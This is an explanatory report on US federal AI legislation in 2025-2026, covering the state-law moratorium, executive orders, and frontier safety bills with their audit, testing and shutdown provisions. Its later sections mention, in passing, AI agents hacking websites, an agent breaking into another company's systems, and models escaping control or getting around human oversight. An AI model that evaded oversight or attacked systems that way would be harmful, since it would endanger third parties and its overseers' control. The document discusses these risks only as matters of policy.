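On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI, and it set no federal rules to replace them.

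Republicans put the moratorium in this bill because the Senate can pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, without the usual 60 votes. Every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to a $42 billion program that helps states extend broadband. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said this would force states to choose between the money and their consumer protections. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it.

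Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and did not want to endanger the broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with clearer exemptions, but she then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the moratorium.

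The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium early on July 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, the House agreed on July 3 by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

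The industry was also preparing for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favor a light national framework and opposes some who have written strict state laws. Meta set up its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium.

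### Cruz's framework and the light-touch case

On September 10, 2025, Cruz published a legislative framework for a "light-touch" approach, with few federal AI rules and more reliance on existing law. One of its five parts dealt with preventing a patchwork of state regulation, and the others with innovation, free speech, fraud and human dignity.

Its first bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies test AI products without following some federal rules. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) describe the process in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. A company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change a rule, and would have to show that its product's benefits outweigh the risks. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, after which the White House could presume that it did not object. A waiver would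 last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all.

Public Citizen, a watchdog group, called this "corporate immunity", which overstates it, because companies would remain liable under civil and criminal law and would have to report incidents. But the bill would treat an agency's failure to respond as approval, and a waiver could last ten years, which is long for an experiment.

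The broader case for light-touch regulation rests on four claims. One is that regulators do not know enough to write general rules for AI. At the May hearing, Cruz mocked the idea that engineers need government guidance to build AI responsibly. R Street's paper makes the related argument that agencies write rules and then fail to update them, citing a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations.

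The survey does not show how many regulations are obsolete, though, because an old rule may still be a good one. Ignorance about AI can also be a reason to assign people to study it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told senators in 2023 that the country needed an agency working on AI full time because there was so much to keep up with. R Street praises trial and error in policy, but preemption would prevent states from trying their own AI laws.

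Supporters also argue that compliance costs favor large firms, because a company like Google can pay lawyers to follow dozens of different state laws and a start-up can't. Kratsios made this argument at a hearing on the day Cruz released his framework.

Legislators can answer the argument about costs by exempting small companies. California did so in SB 53, a September 2025 law that puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can also cope with differing laws by following the strictest. Smith told the Senate that most large American companies already apply European privacy law across the United States because it is more efficient. But this gives one government influence over everyone else, and Cruz objects to any single state having that power. The argument about costs is a good one where state laws conflict, but it supports uniform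 rules, which could be strict or weak.

Another argument is that existing law already covers most harms. In his September remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, Cruz says that judges regularly apply consumer protection, contract and negligence law to AI, and that whatever is illegal without AI will remain illegal with it. But a law that punishes someone for attacking a hospital's network does not require the AI developer to test its model. Contract and negligence law are also mostly state law, so if Congress overrides state law too broadly, it will remove some of the protection that Cruz relies on.

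Above all, Cruz argued that heavy regulation would help China win. He said the United States had led in internet technology because Congress left it alone in the 1990s, and he cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes that he described as lasting ten years. The moratorium originally ran for three years, and it restricted taxes rather than consumer protection. Durbin drew the opposite lesson from the same history, saying that Congress had given online platforms breathing space and that the results included child exploitation and online drug sales. Altman replied "not particularly" when a Republican senator asked him in 2025 whether the internet age had protected children well.

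Requiring American companies to publish a safety plan would slow them much less than making them wait for government approval. Schatz did not think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval, although Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licenses in 2023. Smith argued that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, so the United States had to win other countries' trust. He wanted a lightweight American approach that could influence foreign rules, because "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing".

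### Europe as a model and as a warning

Both sides cited the European Union's AI Act. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal pointed out that the European Parliament was already acting and said the United States needed to lead. Two years later, Cruz's main warning was about Europe. He said the American and European economies had been almost equal in 1993, and the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. Altman told senators that OpenAI staff joked about launching each great new product "not available in the EU". Lehane complained that some states were copying European rules.

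Cruz's figures are weak evidence about the AI Act, which came into force only in August 2024. He also attributed part of the American lead to shale oil and gas. Under the Act, companies assess most high-risk systems themselves and developers do not need a license for a general-purpose model, so it does not work mainly by prior approval. Altman's example is better evidence because it concerns delays his own company experienced.

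In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months and to simplify some duties. Most of those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal supports R Street's argument that detailed rules struggle to keep up with AI. But the Commission proposed to keep the high-risk rules, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Act also has more in common with Cruz's approach than he suggested. It was one of the first AI laws to provide for regulatory sandboxes, according to *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

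### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December, before either chamber had voted on the proposal.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), gave federal agencies several ways to pressure states.

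- The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
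- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC would explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

The order can't repeal a state law. A president can tell federal lawyers to challenge one in court, but judges decide whether it stands. Agencies can override state law only with powers Congress has given them, and can attach conditions to grants only within limits that Congress and the courts set. Trump implicitly recognized this by telling his advisers to draft a bill. He told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still challenge state laws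 in those areas in court.

The early effects were limited. Later that December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that created a state office for AI transparency, as Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) notes. The Commerce Department's list and the FTC's statement were due in mid-March, but neither had appeared when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote its analysis after March 20. The FCC had not begun its proceeding by then either.

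### Two Republican plans in March 2026

Blackburn published a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, on March 18, 2026, two days before the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both covered many AI issues, but Blackburn's draft combined them in one bill, while the White House framework was four pages of recommendations without legislative text. The law firm Alston & Bird found that Blackburn's draft generally reflected the White House's priorities, while another firm, Steptoe, called the draft a "distinctly different regulatory approach". The two plans share many topics but would impose very different duties.

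| Subject | Blackburn's draft, March 18 | White House framework, March 20 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Leaves general state laws in place, and lets states protect children more strictly | Overrides state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with exceptions |
| Liability | Creates a duty of care for chatbot developers and new rights to sue | Stops states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models |
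| Section 230 | Repeals it | Makes no proposal |
| Enforcement | Gives federal and state enforcers more authority | Relies on existing agencies and creates no new rulemaking body |
| Jobs | Requires reports on jobs lost to AI | Expands federal research on how AI changes work |

Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium, and her draft would use federal law mostly to add duties. The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development at all, arguing that development crosses state borders and affects national security. It also wanted to ensure that states did not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be legal without AI.

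The exceptions were substantial. States could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, keep their zoning powers over data centers, and set rules for their own use of AI. But the exception for children covers "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, so it is unclear whether a state law written specifically for children's chatbots would survive. The December order had protected child safety laws without that qualification.

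Davis Wright Tremaine found other ambiguities. A business may lawfully talk to customers without AI, so a state rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves might count as an undue burden. The liability proposal also seems to conflict with the consumer protection exception. Under state product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable when people misuse its product in a foreseeable way. For example, a carmaker could not excuse brakes that fail above the speed limit on the grounds that speeding is illegal. Families have made similar design defect claims about chatbots after a child's death, and the framework might block such claims.

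The White House also endorsed some issue-specific measures, including protections for children who use AI and a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas. It wanted Congress to leave the copyright question of fair use to the courts.

R Street welcomed the framework, and House Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a national law. But Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that even a Republican Congress would struggle to turn the framework into law. On the day of its release, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order. They included Ted Lieu, who had led the House task force with Obernolte.

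Another sponsor, Don Beyer of Virginia, said that states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development". Cantwell had also called for a federal framework after the vote in July. Both were open to a national law, so a lot depended on the protections Congress would offer in exchange for overriding the states. The White House offered very little on frontier AI. It wanted national security agencies to understand the most capable models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers, but did not propose that developers test their models or report incidents.

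## The frontier AI bills of 2026 and why no comprehensive law has passed

The White House left duties to test frontier models and report incidents out of its March 2026 framework, but such duties had been proposed before. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency with emergency powers to stop dangerous work, sorted AI systems into tiers by risk and required permits for the riskiest ones. The bill resembled the 2023 licensing framework but was written as a full statute. It never reached a committee.

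That December, a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, took up part of the idea in a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024)). But they introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended, and Romney was retiring.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text released for comment before formal introduction. In 2024 he had called it foolish to try to settle AI policy in one big bill. He worked on the draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party joined them. LawAI, a research group on AI law, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws. Trahan wrote that the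 hacking abilities of a new AI model, Mythos, had persuaded her to support the bill.

The comprehensive draft combined federal rules for frontier developers with existing bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy use of data centers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One of those bills would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

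Its main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge and manage "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would have to cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

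In return, the draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said these included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law that makes developers summarize their training data. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards that replaced the frontier laws.

Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed to stronger state laws on child safety and consumer protection. That example is weaker than Carson's point, because the draft exempted state laws on the use and deployment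 of AI, which include most child safety rules for chatbots. Critics feared that the preemption clause would reach further in practice.

Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had also undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping rules.

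### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, its six sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and any company that had trained or begun training one, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the June draft had left out companies with revenue of $50 million or less. That would have exempted a well-funded start-up that had built a powerful model but not yet sold anything. The July bill covered such a company but imposed lighter duties on smaller developers.

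The sponsors also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires the deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident", a condition the June draft did not contain. A model that helped with many small attacks might therefore never meet the threshold, however much harm the attacks did together.

Federally licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would assess the developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that these auditors would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by their willful misconduct. Their reports to the government would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. This exemption would keep some of the most useful documents from the public, although Trahan later said the bill would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can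 see it".

Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had criticized the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date because of its auditing rules and narrower preemption. The bill would still override some state laws for three years. The House referred it to at least two committees, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

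### The warnings of September 2026

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. A House bill written in response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the office of Representative Whitesides.

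In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that their statements revived two older bills. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking public websites and saying "industry-led evaluations are not enough". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security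 order shutdowns.

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. He rejected a moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The bills that Hawley, Lieu and Trahan were promoting, however, called for tests, audits and a way to shut a model down, not a moratorium.

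Some people on the left were skeptical too. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending investors' money so quickly. A company in that position would gain if its rivals slowed down as well. This possible motive is a reason to check who benefits from the details of a bill, but it does not show that the risks are exaggerated.

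### What Anthropic proposed

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The bill would override some state laws.

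Anthropic said these were sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The word "imminent" supports this criticism, because officials may have good evidence that a model is dangerous long before they can show that harm is close.

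Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in November, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training as well as releases. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

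### Three proposals after the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. California Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to Schumer's SAFE framework.

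All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
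| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, held by the commerce secretary |
| Sponsors' parties | Democratic | Democratic | Both |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to the licensing that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government stop a dangerous model, but companies would have no binding federal standard for judging in advance what was acceptable.

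Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

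Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Trump signed it in the summer of 2027, most of its rules would start around the time his successor takes office.

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws when the sponsors published an outline on November 19. Maloy said it left room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about her revised bill, but he had not joined it. The removal of preemption may be one reason, since he had worked for months to get it into a bill.

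These bills give the government broad powers over very few companies, so their supporters can call them either comprehensive or targeted. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Beyer's office called the SAFE AI Act the "most comprehensive legislation to date" on frontier safety. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the Florida Republican Scott Franklin says the July FRONTIER Act "takes a targeted approach" by covering only a handful of companies. Both descriptions are fair. The bills would require testing of the model that a criminal might use against a hospital, but they would not help an older applicant rejected by a hiring program.

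### What polls show

Americans favor more AI regulation in general. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. A poll for the newsletter Transformer in late 2026 found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues.

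In these polls, Pew and Gallup did not ask people to choose between one broad law and several narrow ones, so supporters of either approach can cite the results, as can supporters of state laws.

### Testing the explanations

A good explanation for why Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law should also fit the fact that most narrow bills stalled but the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

The dispute over preemption explains well why the broad bills have not passed, since it set most Republicans against most Democrats and some conservatives, such as Roy. Among the narrow bills, it helps explain the deadlock over the Kids Online Safety Act but not the failure of the bills on copyright or elections. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause overriding state law, so this dispute did not divide its supporters.

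The Senate's 60-vote threshold only partly explains why AI bills stall. The Senate easily passed the DEFIANCE Act and the Kids Online Safety Act, but House leaders did not schedule a vote on either, though a simple majority is enough to pass a bill there. The frontier bills had a similar problem in the Senate. In September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no AI bill that was going to get a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. The TAKE IT DOWN Act needed little Senate time because nobody objected, and Melania Trump's campaign for it probably helped it get a House vote.

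Rivalry between committees matters more for broad bills, because they have to satisfy more chairs. That may be one reason Obernolte and Trahan separated the frontier rules from the rest of their draft. But committees were not the reason eleven AI bills were still waiting for a House vote in September. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also benefited from the fact that Ted Cruz, who co-wrote it, chaired the Senate committee that handled it.

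White House opposition is a strong explanation for why no comprehensive law passed in 2025 and 2026, since Trump could veto a frontier bill and few Republicans wanted to defy him. But it does not explain why none passed in 2023 and 2024, when President Biden was using an executive order to make developers report their safety tests. White House support has also not been enough to pass narrow bills, such as those on child safety and digital replicas.

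The Trump administration has also adopted some of what the bills would require. In June, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Hawley made a similar argument for his own bill in September, saying he wanted to "firm it up" so that testing would continue. Trump may therefore object less to testing than to a law that limits his discretion.

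The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. In June many observers expected the Great American AI Act to fail because some companies and members of Congress opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But AI companies have not acted as a single lobby. They have supported different bills and candidates, and Microsoft endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Lobbying could help explain why bills that would cost companies money, such as those requiring consent for training data, stalled. It is a poor explanation for the election bills, which ran into free speech objections.

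Fear of losing to China applies mainly to rules that might slow frontier developers. It has little to do with fake campaign videos or chatbots that flirt with children, so it cannot explain why bills on those subjects stalled. It was also not a reason to oppose the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because removing sexual images does not slow research.

The speed at which AI changes has made laws harder to draft. Rules for AI systems that build their successors were a much larger concern in December than in June. But the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act turned a draft into a bill in only seven weeks, and Congress has failed to act on some harms that have hardly changed since 2023. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is less likely to go out of date because it covers fake images no matter how someone made them.

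### The comparison with privacy law

Congress has also tried for years to pass a general privacy law. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor. California's leaders objected that it would override their state's stronger law, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. House Republican leaders had concerns, and the committee cancelled its markup of the bill.

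The history of privacy legislation fits the preemption explanation closely. About 20 states have passed general privacy laws, which gives companies a stronger reason to want one federal rule and gives the states more to lose. The history also suggests that Trump's opposition does not fully explain the failure of comprehensive AI bills, because the 2022 privacy bill failed under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress despite almost unanimous support in committee. Congress did pass narrower privacy laws in the 1990s, including laws on children's data and financial records, but they left large gaps that Congress has still not filled decades later.

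### Plans for the new Congress

All the unfinished bills will expire in early January 2027. Democrats could then hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a November 19 letter from John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). That would leave them at least four votes short of 60, and much further from overriding a veto.

AI has become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer, wants mandatory safeguards, liability for AI companies and changes to Senate procedure. He said that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He also proposed a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee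 and asked colleagues to consider banning AI that improves itself. Lieu had already privately pitched a select committee to House Democratic leaders.

A new committee could give members more time to learn about AI. It would not remove the overlap between existing committees unless it could write bills itself, and Hickenlooper described his as a complement to the others.

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar have been working on another bill with Cruz. It builds on an AI innovation and accountability bill that a committee approved in the previous Congress. They had not released the text by mid-September, when Thune was unsure whether the bill would advance. Cantwell was not part of the talks, and she opposes both a light-touch approach and preempting state laws with a weak federal standard. Thune will lose control of the Senate schedule in January. Democrats will still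 need Republican votes, though, and he and Cruz are among the few senior Republicans who have been working on a bill.
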